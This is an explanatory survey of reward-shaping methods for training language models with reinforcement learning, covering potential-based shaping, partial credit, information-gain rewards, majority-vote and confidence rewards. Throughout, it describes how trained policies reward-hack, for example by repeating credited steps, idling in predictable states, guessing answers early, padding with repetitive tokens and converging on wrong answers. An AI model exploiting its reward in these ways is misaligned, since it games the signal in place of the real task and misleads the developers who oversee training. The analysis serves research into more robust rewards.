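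Even the ideal potential may not help much in practice. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested it in a simulated game between a broker and a trader whose optimal solution could be calculated. The researchers trained five pairs of policies with PPO. In each pair, one policy used the original reward and the other used shaping based on the exact values. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. It also increased the spread of the rewards at each step by about 75%. Five pairs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but these results don't show a reliable one.

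Part of the reason may be that PPO never uses the complete sum in which the potentials cancel. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that PPO uses single-step rewards, sums over short horizons and rescaled rewards. In the corridor, standing still at distance 5 earns 0.05 per step, and jumping into the pit from distance 4 earns 4 at once, because the potential rises from −4 to 0. Neither is a good choice over the whole episode, but a learner's estimates of future reward may at first be too inaccurate to reflect that. The paper predicts that shaping will increase deaths in lava early in training, even though dying is never optimal.

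### Clipping and normalising the reward

Training software often transforms rewards before the algorithm uses them, and this can undo the cancellation. If the software replaces negative rewards with zero, the step back in the corridor has no penalty while the step forward still gives 1.04, so the agent can again gain reward by looping. Multiplying all shaping rewards by one constant is harmless because it only rescales the potential, but if the multiplier changes during an episode, the rewards no longer fully cancel.

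The potential can change during training without changing which policy is optimal, as long as each move subtracts the potential that applied when the learner entered the state it is leaving. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential during training. An arbitrary bonus that varies over time can change which policy is optimal.

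GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can cancel a designer's attempt to make shaping rewards less influential. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail and collect shaping rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the designer makes the shaping rewards ten times smaller, the standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller and the advantages stay the same. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that changing one answer's reward can also change the advantages of other answers whose rewards did not change.

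Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this can do. Wang, an independent researcher, trained 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step the model predicted a few features of what it would see next, and its reward was 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, while the reward for completing the task is 10. But when every attempt in a group failed, much of the difference in reward between attempts came from the prediction rewards, and the division scaled that difference up to full size.

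Models of all three sizes ended up predicting perfectly but completing no tasks. They had learned to stay in predictable situations until the 50-step limit. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with a success rate of 0% or 1% at coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, that model completed 51.6% of tasks. Without the prediction reward, it completed 52.6% under the same modified algorithm and 49.5% under ordinary GRPO. The change removed the harm, but the prediction reward still brought no measurable benefit.

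This is not a clean test of the 1999 theorem, because the potential scores the policy's own predictions. A policy can change a state's potential by predicting differently, so the starting potential is no longer the same for every policy. Most of the comparisons also used one training run each. However, the coefficient cancels because of the algebra, and the same cancellation would affect any small reward that dominates the differences within a group.

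### Dead ends

Potential-based shaping does not remove the dead end. Suppose the goal lies just behind a wall and the only way round begins in the opposite direction. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, the best policy is still to go round the wall, but every early step along that route lowers Φ. A learner that has never reached the goal has no reason to take those steps. If Φ is instead minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, each step along that path raises Φ, but the designer needs to know the path to calculate it. The same problem arises in proofs, where a good step may replace one hard subgoal with three easy ones and so raise the number of unproved subgoals.

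In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) use the learner's own behaviour to find dead ends. They begin with a simple distance reward, which is 1 if the episode ends at the goal and otherwise minus the final distance to it. The goal still has the highest reward, but the learner can settle at a nearby point where every small change increases the distance.

Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs the policy twice from the same start toward the same goal. The endpoint of each sibling attempt serves as an "anti-goal" for the other to avoid. An attempt that fails receives a reward equal to its distance from the anti-goal minus its distance from the goal, capped at zero. The update always includes the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It includes the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal or the two ended within a set distance ε of each other. Training tends to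 pull the policy toward the closer attempt, so its endpoint is a good guess at where the dead end lies.

Suppose one attempt ends against the wall, 2 metres from the goal, and its sibling ends 6 metres from the goal and 7 metres from the first attempt. The sibling would earn −6 under the simple reward, but with the anti-goal it earns 0, the maximum for a failure. If the sibling had instead ended near the wall, 3 metres from the goal and 1 metre from the first attempt, it would earn −3 under the simple reward and −2 with the anti-goal. Adding the anti-goal therefore reverses the ranking, so that the sibling scores higher for getting away from the wall than for ending near it.

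The designer also doesn't need to schedule the removal of the distance reward, because it disappears as the policy succeeds. Once one sibling reaches the goal, the anti-goal and the goal are practically the same place, so the two distances cancel, a failed attempt earns about zero, and only the outcome reward remains.

Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry on four tasks. In a two-dimensional maze, PPO with the simple distance reward got stuck in a corridor at the top in all five runs and never reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it found the goal in all five. Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal, learned to reach the actual goal in one run of five. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot, PPO again failed with the distance reward but succeeded with Sibling Rivalry. Hindsight Experience Replay found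 the goal in three of five runs but did not reach it consistently.

The problem with the distance reward was less obvious in the other two tasks. In one, the learner moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a pattern. It never needed to increase its distance from the goal. But early in training it acted almost at random, so switching a pixel on usually made the pattern worse, and it soon stopped switching pixels altogether. In a building task in the game Minecraft, the learner similarly stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame both problems. However, Hindsight Experience Replay also learned the pixel task quickly, and the Minecraft test did not include a detailed comparison with other methods.

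In the most severe U-shaped mazes, where nearly every point on the route is farther from the goal than the dead end, the method's success depended on a careful choice of ε. The method also requires repeating the same start and goal and measuring the distance between any two end states. Language model training already repeats each question several times, but a useful distance between two failed proofs is much harder to define. Trott and colleagues did not test the method on text.

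Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued more radically in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that an ambitious objective can deceive a search, because the stepping stones toward it often do not resemble it. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards behaviour that differs from what the search has already found. In a maze, a dead end soon stops earning reward because the search has been there before, while unexplored corridors that lead away from the goal can earn it. But the search also loses any useful guidance from the objective. In a large space most new behaviour is useless, and a language model could go on writing new wrong proofs indefinitely. A related method, which rewards a learner for reaching states that it predicts poorly, ran into this problem on Trott and colleagues' pixel task. It failed, they explain, because reaching many different patterns is unlikely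 to teach a learner how to produce the one it needs.

### Edit distance to a target text

The simplest distance between two texts is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used it to train models to produce a 68-character film quotation. The dense reward was 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The model received the sparse reward only if its text contained the exact quotation, with a deduction for surplus words so that it could not get full reward by rambling until the quotation appeared. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation.

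| Model | Before training | Sparse reward | Edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

Edit distance helped most when the model already produced the quotation in about 0.5% of attempts. It was unnecessary for the model that started at 3.5% and did not help the one that started at zero, even though every partly matching text earned some reward. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense and accurate rewards can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the original model. The result for Qwen3-8B suggests that the behaviour cannot be entirely absent, at least with this reward.

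Correcting the last error also adds only 0.015 to the reward, because a text with one wrong character out of 68 already scores 0.985. In one comparison, the researchers first trained a model on the quotation so that it was more likely to produce it. That model then did worse with edit distance than with the sparse reward, and the researchers suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive for an exact match.

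In mathematics, the string distance between an answer and the correct one is a poor measure of how close the reasoning was to being right. If the correct answer is 117, then 118 and 917 are both one edit away, but one may come from a small slip and the other from a wrong method.

### Partial credit for steps of a solution

In their second experiment, Clay and colleagues therefore measured progress through the solution itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The answer is 117. A second language model, with 32 billion parameters, checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up a correct method to noticing that the solution (0, 0) has been counted twice.

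The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training. Training with a reward only for the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, and training with partial credit raised it to 92.2%. Both the partial-credit reward and the test were specific to this one problem, so the result shows that partial credit can get a model past a stage at which correct answers are rare, but not that the model became better at other mathematics.

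The researchers set the milestone credits at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so the first three milestones together are worth only 0.20 and the last two are worth 0.40. With an equal credit of, say, 0.15 per milestone, a policy could complete three steps, stop, and keep 0.45 without the risk of going further. A correct final answer earns 1 regardless of the milestones. The near miss 118, which results from forgetting the double count, earns 0.6.

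Clay and colleagues also added penalties against farming. They write that policies trained on dense rewards frequently repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. An attempt that does not reach the correct answer loses 0.3 if the judge finds such repetition. Any attempt that does not end with an answer in the required format loses 0.5. The total cannot fall below zero, so a policy that completes three milestones and then keeps repeating steps earns nothing. Each milestone counts only once, which prevents the unlimited reward of the corridor loop, but repetition might still lead the judge to mark a step as present. Clay and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so it is unclear how much farming the penalties prevented.

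The researchers first trained one version of the model to avoid the correct answer. When they then trained it with partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most an attempt can earn without the correct answer, but its success rate stayed at 0%. They interpret the climb as the model relearning the intermediate steps, which is plausible. But a designer who watched only the average reward would have thought the model was making steady progress toward the correct answer.

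### Tests passed and similarity to a reference

The share of tests passed is another measure of distance, and it gave much better results than an all-or-nothing reward in Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming experiment. But a policy can still get stuck when trained on it. Suppose a program has to sort lists, and six of its ten tests use lists that are already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged passes 60% of the tests. A half-finished sorting routine may scramble every list and pass none, although it is much closer to a correct program. The policy then has to give up a reward of 0.6 to make progress, just as the learner in the maze has to walk away from the goal.

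Rewarding similarity to a reference solution can also penalise correct solutions. A correct proof by a different method may share little with the reference, while a copy of the reference with one inequality reversed is wrong but almost identical to it. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, the judge accepted several methods, including factoring and the quadratic formula, and the trained model found valid solutions that differed from the reference. A reward for similarity would have pushed the model away from those solutions.

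## Information gain as a reward

Edit distance and similarity to a reference compare texts, so they can penalize a correct solution that looks unusual. A designer can avoid this by rewarding information gain instead, because a language model usually gives the right answer a higher probability after it finds a useful fact, whatever method it is following. Researchers use "information gain" or a similar name for three different rewards, and a policy can game each of them differently.

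| Reward | What goes in | What earns reward | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | A model's predictions of what the learner will observe | Errors in those predictions, or improvement in them | Watching random noise, or forgetting and relearning |
| Own uncertainty | The policy's probabilities for possible answers or actions | Greater certainty, or a change of course | Becoming certain of a wrong answer |
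| Right answer | The probability of an answer known to be correct | A rise in that probability | Guessing or stating the answer before finding evidence |

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards encourage a learner to explore before it has found any outcome reward. The learner trains a second model to predict part of what it will observe, such as the next camera image. The simplest curiosity reward is this model's prediction error, on the assumption that large errors mark places worth visiting.

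This assumption fails if the environment contains something random, such as a television that shows static. Suppose the screen shows one of eight equally likely patterns each time the learner looks, and the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the pattern that appeared. A model that has learned everything it can gives each pattern a probability of 1/8, so its error is always 2.08. A learner that receives this error as a bonus can keep collecting it by watching the screen forever.

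In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the reduction in error instead. If the model starts by giving each pattern a probability of 1%, its error is 4.61, and the agent can earn at most 2.53 from watching the screen before the model has nothing left to learn. Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), a 2016 method, likewise rewards information gained about how the environment works.

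In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) tested both kinds of reward on images with random labels. The learner chose among four groups of images, with label noise ranging from none to 75%. When rewarded for prediction error, it favoured the noisiest group. The paper's own reward measures how strongly an example pushes the model's parameters in the directions they have recently been moving. Noise pushes them in inconsistent directions that cancel over time. Under this reward, the learner divided its attention almost evenly among the groups.

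They chose this measure partly because a falling error is an imperfect sign of learning. A model's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly, or rise before performance improves. A reward for error reduction would be zero during the plateau and negative during the rise, even if the model was learning something useful.

### Learning progress on a sealed test

A reward for improvement also depends on the examples that the designer uses to measure it. If these come from the learner's own recent experience, the learner can seek out experience on which improvement is easy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine a stricter version. "Compression progress" is Schmidhuber's term for getting better at predicting, because a model that predicts data well can also compress it. The reward for update *t* is

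*r_t* = E(θ_{*t*−1}) − E(θ_*t*)

where θ_*t* is the model after the update and E is its average error on a fixed set of test conditions, the sealed audit. Adding up the rewards cancels every intermediate value and leaves E(θ₀) − E(θ_*T*), the error at the start minus the error at the end. The learner therefore cannot keep earning reward unless its audit error keeps falling, and the total is limited because the error has a lower bound.

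The proof assumes that the designer fixes the audit independently of training and that the learner cannot change, select or inspect it. The reward must also be signed, so that it subtracts losses as well as adding gains. In practice the designer has only a finite panel of test examples, so the measured error may differ from a model's true error by up to Δ. Mittal and Gupta prove that the total reward then exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, because only the first and last measurements remain in the sum. This limit does not grow with the length of training. They also checked the core of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

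"Goodhart-resistant" here means only that the theorem limits how far the reward can overstate improvement on the audit. Mittal and Gupta stress that the audit may not capture everything a designer cares about. The limit is useful only if Δ is small for every model that training could reach. If a large neural network can memorise the panel, Δ is too large for the limit to offer any protection.

Experiments on small grid puzzles tested what happens when each assumption fails. Measured progress was about 29 or 30 on the learner's own training stream, but about 0.73 on the sealed audit. Training directly on a reusable panel of 24 examples produced apparent progress of 2.39, although performance on fresh examples got worse. An attacker who saw only the released scores made 8,000 queries and overfitted a 200-example panel in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores before release stopped this attack.

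Rewarding audit progress brought a modest benefit. A scheduler chose what to train on from 24 learnable puzzle families and eight families of pure noise. When it was rewarded for prediction error, 50.4% of training went to noise and accuracy was 33.8%. Rewarding audit progress instead reduced the share of noise to 21.9% and raised accuracy to 38.7%. Choosing at random, with 25.0% of training on noise, reached 37.6%, so most of the improvement over prediction error came from avoiding the damage that rewarding it had caused.

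### Becoming certain of a wrong answer

A reward for reducing the model's uncertainty about the answer needs no answer key, so a designer can use it on open-ended tasks. But certainty can rise without evidence. Suppose a model gives four possible answers a probability of 25% each. It then writes an unsupported claim and now gives one wrong answer 97% and each of the others 1%. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, falls from 1.39 to 0.17, so the reward for the step is 1.22. If the reward were instead the change in the log-probability of the right answer, it would be -3.22.

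*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a related reward for assistants that have to ask for missing details. For example, the request "book me a flight next week" lacks a departure airport and a budget. After the user replies to a question, InfoPO calculates the log-probability of the assistant's actual next action twice, once with the reply in the transcript and once with the reply replaced by "No information found". The difference, averaged over the action's tokens, is the reward for the question. If the user names an airport and the assistant then searches for flights from there, the reply made that search much more likely, so the question earns a high reward.

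Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The proof compares the action's probability with its average over all the replies the user might have given. The placeholder only approximates that average, and any mismatch adds to the expected reward. They also prove that an assistant needs a minimum amount of this information to reach a given success rate. For eight equally likely intentions and a 90% success rate, the minimum is about 1.56 nats.

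In this theorem, information gain is necessary but not sufficient for success. An assistant could ask the user for a random code and repeat it in its next action. The action would depend heavily on the reply, so the question would earn a high reward without helping anyone, as watching the noisy television would. Kong and colleagues report that high rewards in their experiments fell mostly on turns relevant to the task, which suggests that this exploit was uncommon.

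InfoPO also limits the reward's influence with a variance gate. It normalises outcome rewards and information gains separately within each group of attempts, then multiplies the information term by a factor that falls from one half toward zero as the group's outcomes become more varied. Information gain therefore has the most influence when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This lets the agent keep learning from such groups, but Wang's household agents learned to seek predictable situations in groups where every attempt failed. Kong and colleagues report scores 14% to 16% higher than those of GRPO-based methods across benchmarks for clarifying requests, writing code with a user and using tools.

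### The probability of the right answer

If the designer knows the right answer, the reward can follow that answer's probability directly. For an agent that searches the web over several turns, the usual formula is

gain_*t* = log p(*a* | *q*, turns 1 to *t*) − log p(*a* | *q*, turns 1 to *t* − 1)

where *a* is the right answer and *q* is the question. To calculate it, the training software appends the right answer to the transcript after each turn and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens. The agent itself never sees this appended text.

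The gains over an attempt sum to the last log-probability minus the first, because the intermediate terms cancel. This resembles potential-based shaping, except that the final potential is not zero, so the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy does not apply.

The cancellation also depends on keeping the negative gains. Suppose the right answer's probability is 0.2 before the first turn and then 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 after successive turns. The table compares three ways of counting the gains.

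| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gains | +0.92 | −0.92 | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| Losses clipped to zero | +0.92 | 0 | +0.92 | 1.83 |
| New highs only | +0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |

With clipping, the agent receives twice as much reward for the same overall progress, and each time its confidence falls and recovers again, it gains another 0.92. Mittal and Gupta measured the equivalent effect across training updates by cycling a model between states. The clipped rewards added up to 1.42, although the signed total was −0.07.

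Signed log-probabilities also discourage guessing. Suppose an agent gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and writes one of them into its reasoning as if it were settled. The correct answer's probability rises to 0.9 if the guess is right and falls to 0.02 if it is wrong. The expected reward for guessing is −1.32, compared with −0.04 if the reward were the plain difference in probability and 0.29 if it used clipped log-probabilities.

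This protection disappears if the model already knows the answer, for example because it saw the question earlier in training. It can then state the answer in the first turn and collect nearly all the available gain without learning to search. Logarithms also exaggerate changes in very small probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 earns a reward of 2.30, more than twice as much as a rise from 0.2 to 0.5, even though a model at 0.001 is still very unlikely to answer correctly.

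### IGPO and the evidence on hacking

*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the signed formula. Its method, IGPO, trains an agent that takes up to ten turns, most of which consist of reasoning, a web search and the search results. The reward for each turn before the last is its information gain. The last turn's outcome reward is the word overlap (F1) between the agent's answer and the correct one, or a penalty if the format is wrong. Within each group of 16 attempts, IGPO normalises the gains and the outcome rewards separately. It then credits each turn with the sum of its own reward and all later ones.

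The table gives the average F1 score, in percent, on seven question-answering benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Neither reward alone performed nearly as well as the combination. The smaller model benefited most, probably because more of its groups contained only wrong answers and so gave GRPO no learning signal. The best earlier search agent in the comparison, DeepResearcher, scored 53.9.

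Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude from the middle row that information gain is not subject to reward hacking, because an unstable reward would usually collapse without outcome supervision. The policy did not collapse in these runs, but this is weaker evidence against milder forms of gaming, since an agent that often guessed early could still have a respectable F1 score.

They also tested whether the agent reached right answers through sound reasoning. They took questions that both the IGPO and GRPO agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer them from the remaining reasoning. For the larger model, Gemini succeeded with 92.0% of IGPO's transcripts and 89.0% of GRPO's. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that IGPO's reasoning is more informative. However, a transcript that stated the answer early, without evidence, would also pass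 this test.

In the clearest failure the researchers found, a training question asked who wrote *Childhood* without specifying which of several works by that name it meant. The agent found Nathalie Sarraute, a correct author, but the answer key listed a different one, so the agent received a gain of −0.81. IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and the researchers found many similarly ambiguous questions in the training data.

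Normalisation creates another weakness, which follows from the formula. IGPO subtracts the group's average gain from each turn's gain and divides by the standard deviation, so an attempt's total depends on how many turns it takes as well as on where it starts and ends. If the average gain in a group is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a search that changes nothing receives +0.2, although its raw gain is 0. An agent in such a group can therefore increase its total reward by making useless searches.

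### Changing the comparison or the scorer

A²TGPO (Chen, Zong et al., 2026) compares each gain only with gains from the same turn of other attempts at the same question. The first search often finds most of the available information, so a typical gain might be 1.0 on the first turn and 0.1 on the third. A third-turn gain of 0.3 would then look low if IGPO pools all turns, but high under A²TGPO, which compares it only with other third-turn gains. If only one attempt reaches a given turn, its gain on that turn counts as zero.

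An early turn also receives credit from more later turns than a late one. A²TGPO divides the accumulated gain by the square root of the number of terms, which keeps the total's typical size similar throughout the attempt. It also permits larger policy updates for turns with high gains. This may speed up learning from useful searches, but it would also strengthen the effect of a turn that scored well through a lucky guess.

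Chen and colleagues report average improvements over existing methods, across three models, of 1.75 points on questions that combine several facts and 1.69 on simpler ones. They describe IGPO as using plain probability differences and normalising gains together with outcome rewards. In IGPO's own tests, that version scored 58.7 with the larger model, 1.5 points below the final version, so part of any advantage over IGPO may come from comparing against the weaker version.

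Gains were also small in *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards individual search queries for information gain. With this reward, a three-billion-parameter model answered 43.0% of questions exactly right on average, 1.6 points more than with the best method that scored only whole attempts and 0.9 points more than with GiGPO, which also scores individual steps. Other forms of step-level credit can therefore provide part of IGPO's much larger improvement over plain GRPO.

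*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) changes the model that does the scoring. The agent chooses documents from a fixed collection over up to three turns. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the right answer's probability from the question and the documents read so far. This calculation leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot raise its reward by writing down a guess. Freezing the scorer also prevents the reward from drifting as the policy changes.

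Dou tested CIGPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents. The table shows F1 scores for CIGPO and GRPO during training, with wrongly formatted answers counted as zero.

| Training step | GRPO | CIGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| 50 | 0.430 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.432 |
| 150 | 0.000 | 0.471 |
| 200 | 0.000 | 0.518 |

GRPO did as well as CIGPO until it began to produce malformed text. Once every attempt received the same format penalty, all advantages were zero, so the model could not recover. This explains why the collapse was permanent but not why it began. CIGPO avoided this problem because its rewards varied from turn to turn, but the experiment does not show whether those rewards had to measure information gain.

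The detailed results are also mixed. Attempts with wrong answers still had an average information gain of 2.10, compared with 4.06 for correct ones. CIGPO's share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% at step 100 to 15.0% at step 200, even though F1 rose. The experiment used one small model and groups of only two attempts. To let the model learn the answer format first, Dou also increased the weight on information gain from 0.1 to 0.3 during training, the opposite of an annealing schedule.

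### High-water marks and caps

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reward useful steps without deducting reward for temporary setbacks. A step earns reward only for the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the right answer above its high-water mark, the highest value reached so far. In the table of counting rules above, the return to 0.5 in turn 3 therefore earns nothing. They prove that the total reward equals the highest log-probability reached minus the starting one, so repeated cycles between the same two values cannot add to it.

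This rule does not deduct reward for a final decline. If the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, the attempt earns 0.92, although the signed total would be −0.69. The rule also makes guessing worthwhile again. The agent that was undecided between two answers would earn 0.29 on average for declaring one of them settled, the same as with clipping. It could also name several candidates in turn, collect the reward when it reached the right one, and then reject that answer without losing the reward.

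The rest of their method limits this incentive. It normalises the outcome reward separately and gives it a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 for information gain. The information reward affects only the reasoning tokens. When the right answer has several acceptable phrasings, the method can use the most probable one, which would also reduce the kind of error that IGPO made with *Childhood*.

The full method beat GRPO on all eight text and image datasets in tests with a three-billion-parameter model. On the four text datasets, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 11.0 points. Each comparison used a single training run. The full method also trained the model directly on its own correct answers, so these gains do not measure the effect of the high-water mark alone.

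*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) caps the reward for each turn when training a model to ask about details that users left out. The reward counts how many missing details a question newly recovers, up to a maximum. The cap is meant to stop one unusually productive question from dominating the comparison with other questions, not to prevent gaming. Counting each detail only once protects against repetition, much as a high-water mark does.

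Even with a cap of 0.5 per turn, an agent could repeat the recovery from 0.2 to 0.5 indefinitely, though it would earn 0.5 each time instead of 0.92. If a designer adds up capped rewards over a conversation, the cap also favours splitting one question into several. If each detail is worth one point and the cap is two, recovering five details with one question would earn two points, while recovering them with five separate questions would earn five. Zhang, Bao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing alternative questions at the same point in the conversation. They add an estimate of how good the final answer will be and subtract a penalty for each turn the model is estimated to need. Their trained model asked for missing information on more than 88% of vague requests without asking too often when requests were complete.

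A designer can also use information gain to guide sampling instead of rewarding it at each turn. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which partly finished attempts to continue, so more of a fixed sampling budget goes to those that have made the right answer more likely. But an attempt that stated the right answer early, without evidence, would still be more likely to be continued and enter the training data.

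## Coherence and learned scores for reasoning steps

Unlike a reward based on the probability of the right answer, a coherence reward doesn't need an answer key, so a designer can use it on questions that nobody has solved. Coherence rewards work, to the extent that they do, because language models tend to be more consistent when they are right, but a perfectly coherent chain of reasoning can still be wrong.

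Suppose a shop cuts the price of an €80 coat by 25% and later raises it by 25%. A model's solution calculates 25% of 80 as 20, so the price falls to €60. It then adds the 20 back and concludes that the coat costs €80 again. The arithmetic is correct and no line contradicts another, but the coat costs €75, because the second 25% is 25% of 60. The solution misinterprets the question, and a check that only compares its lines with each other will miss this. The mistake is also common, so several attempts may well agree on it.

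### Agreement among attempts

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority vote as the reward. The policy answered each question 32 times. Every attempt that matched the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0.

A majority-vote reward is the same as an outcome reward when the most common answer is right, but it pushes training in the opposite direction when that answer is wrong. Suppose six of ten attempts at the coat problem answer 80 and four give the correct answer, 75. Under GRPO, the majority-vote reward gives each 80 an advantage of +0.82 and each 75 an advantage of −1.22. An outcome reward would give them −0.82 and +1.22. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

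Accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model answers each of 60 questions correctly in 60% of attempts. It answers each of another 40 correctly in 20% of attempts, and gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. Its accuracy is 44%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60%. But the model then never answers those 40 questions correctly, so if the designer later switched to an outcome reward, there would be no correct attempts on them to reinforce.

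This calculation treats each question separately, but in practice one network answers them all, and what it learns on one question can help on another. Shafayat and colleagues found signs of this. When they trained on test questions without the answers, the majority vote itself became more accurate, which could not happen in the example above.

In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on three sets of problems and tested it on three others. With the majority-vote reward, peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's on all three training sets. On two of them, it matched the best results of training with true answers, within statistical uncertainty. On the third, DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy reached with true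 answers, and then fell sharply.

The shared network makes this collapse possible because the simplest way to agree on every question is to give the same answer to all of them. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward suddenly rose and the policy moved far from the original model. The policy now wrote essentially random tokens followed by a standard final answer that hardly depended on the question. A similar collapse occurred on MATH, a set of competition problems, after more than two passes through the training questions.

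*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a subtler version, in which the policy reasoned correctly and then gave "0" as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so it does not penalise an answer that contradicts the reasoning. Training on votes also made the solutions shorter, while training on true answers made them longer. All three self-rewarding methods in the comparison collapsed on both training sets. The paper's method, which also uses reworded versions of the questions, was more stable.

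Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse, using a small validation set to decide when. That set needs correct answers, so the method still requires some labeled data. The reward cannot be used for this, because it is highest after the collapse.

Whether a vote helps also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with few examples, with wrong labels, and with rewards the models generated themselves. Qwen models improved on new mathematics and science questions in all three settings. Llama models did not, and neither did Qwen on graph problems, which are rare in its pre-training data. The Llama models reached a perfect training reward sooner, but their reasoning often failed to support their final answers. When the researchers first trained a Llama base model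 on more mathematical text and worked reasoning, it improved in all three settings.

These tests were easier than training without any answers because the training set contained only questions that the model had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. Selecting these questions required the correct answers. It also removed the questions that the model never solved, on which a majority vote can only reinforce a wrong answer.

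Gains can also have other causes. The same paper notes that random or incorrect rewards have sometimes worked as well as true ones in earlier work, and that understated baselines may have exaggerated some improvements. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

### The policy's own confidence

A confidence reward needs only one attempt at each problem. One version, self-certainty, is higher when the policy puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Another rewards low entropy, which measures much the same thing. As with the uncertainty rewards described earlier, a policy can increase either reward by becoming certain of a wrong answer.

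Averaging over tokens makes another exploit possible, which is to pad the solution with predictable text. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 1. If the policy adds 950 tokens of repetition, each with an entropy of 0.01, the average falls to about 0.06, even though the reasoning is no more certain. In the experiments in *Co-rewarding*, a policy trained to reduce entropy repeated a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit.

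In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a majority vote over 16 attempts and self-certainty as rewards. Training with the majority vote initially did as well as training on true answers, but collapsed after 150 steps when the policy learned to produce identical wrong answers. With self-certainty, the reward kept rising, but the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts also collapsed after about 150 steps. By then, the policy was confident in wrong answers and had largely stopped producing correct ones, even occasionally.

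### A judge's rating

A designer can instead ask a second language model to judge whether the reasoning is coherent. The judge can reject a wrong answer even when all the policy's attempts reach it. In the coat example, it might detect that the second 25% applies to 60.

Rahman and colleagues trained three kinds of judge from a 14-billion-parameter model. The first gave only a verdict on the whole solution, the second also marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the third explained its reasoning before marking each step. In one set of experiments, the reward was the final verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

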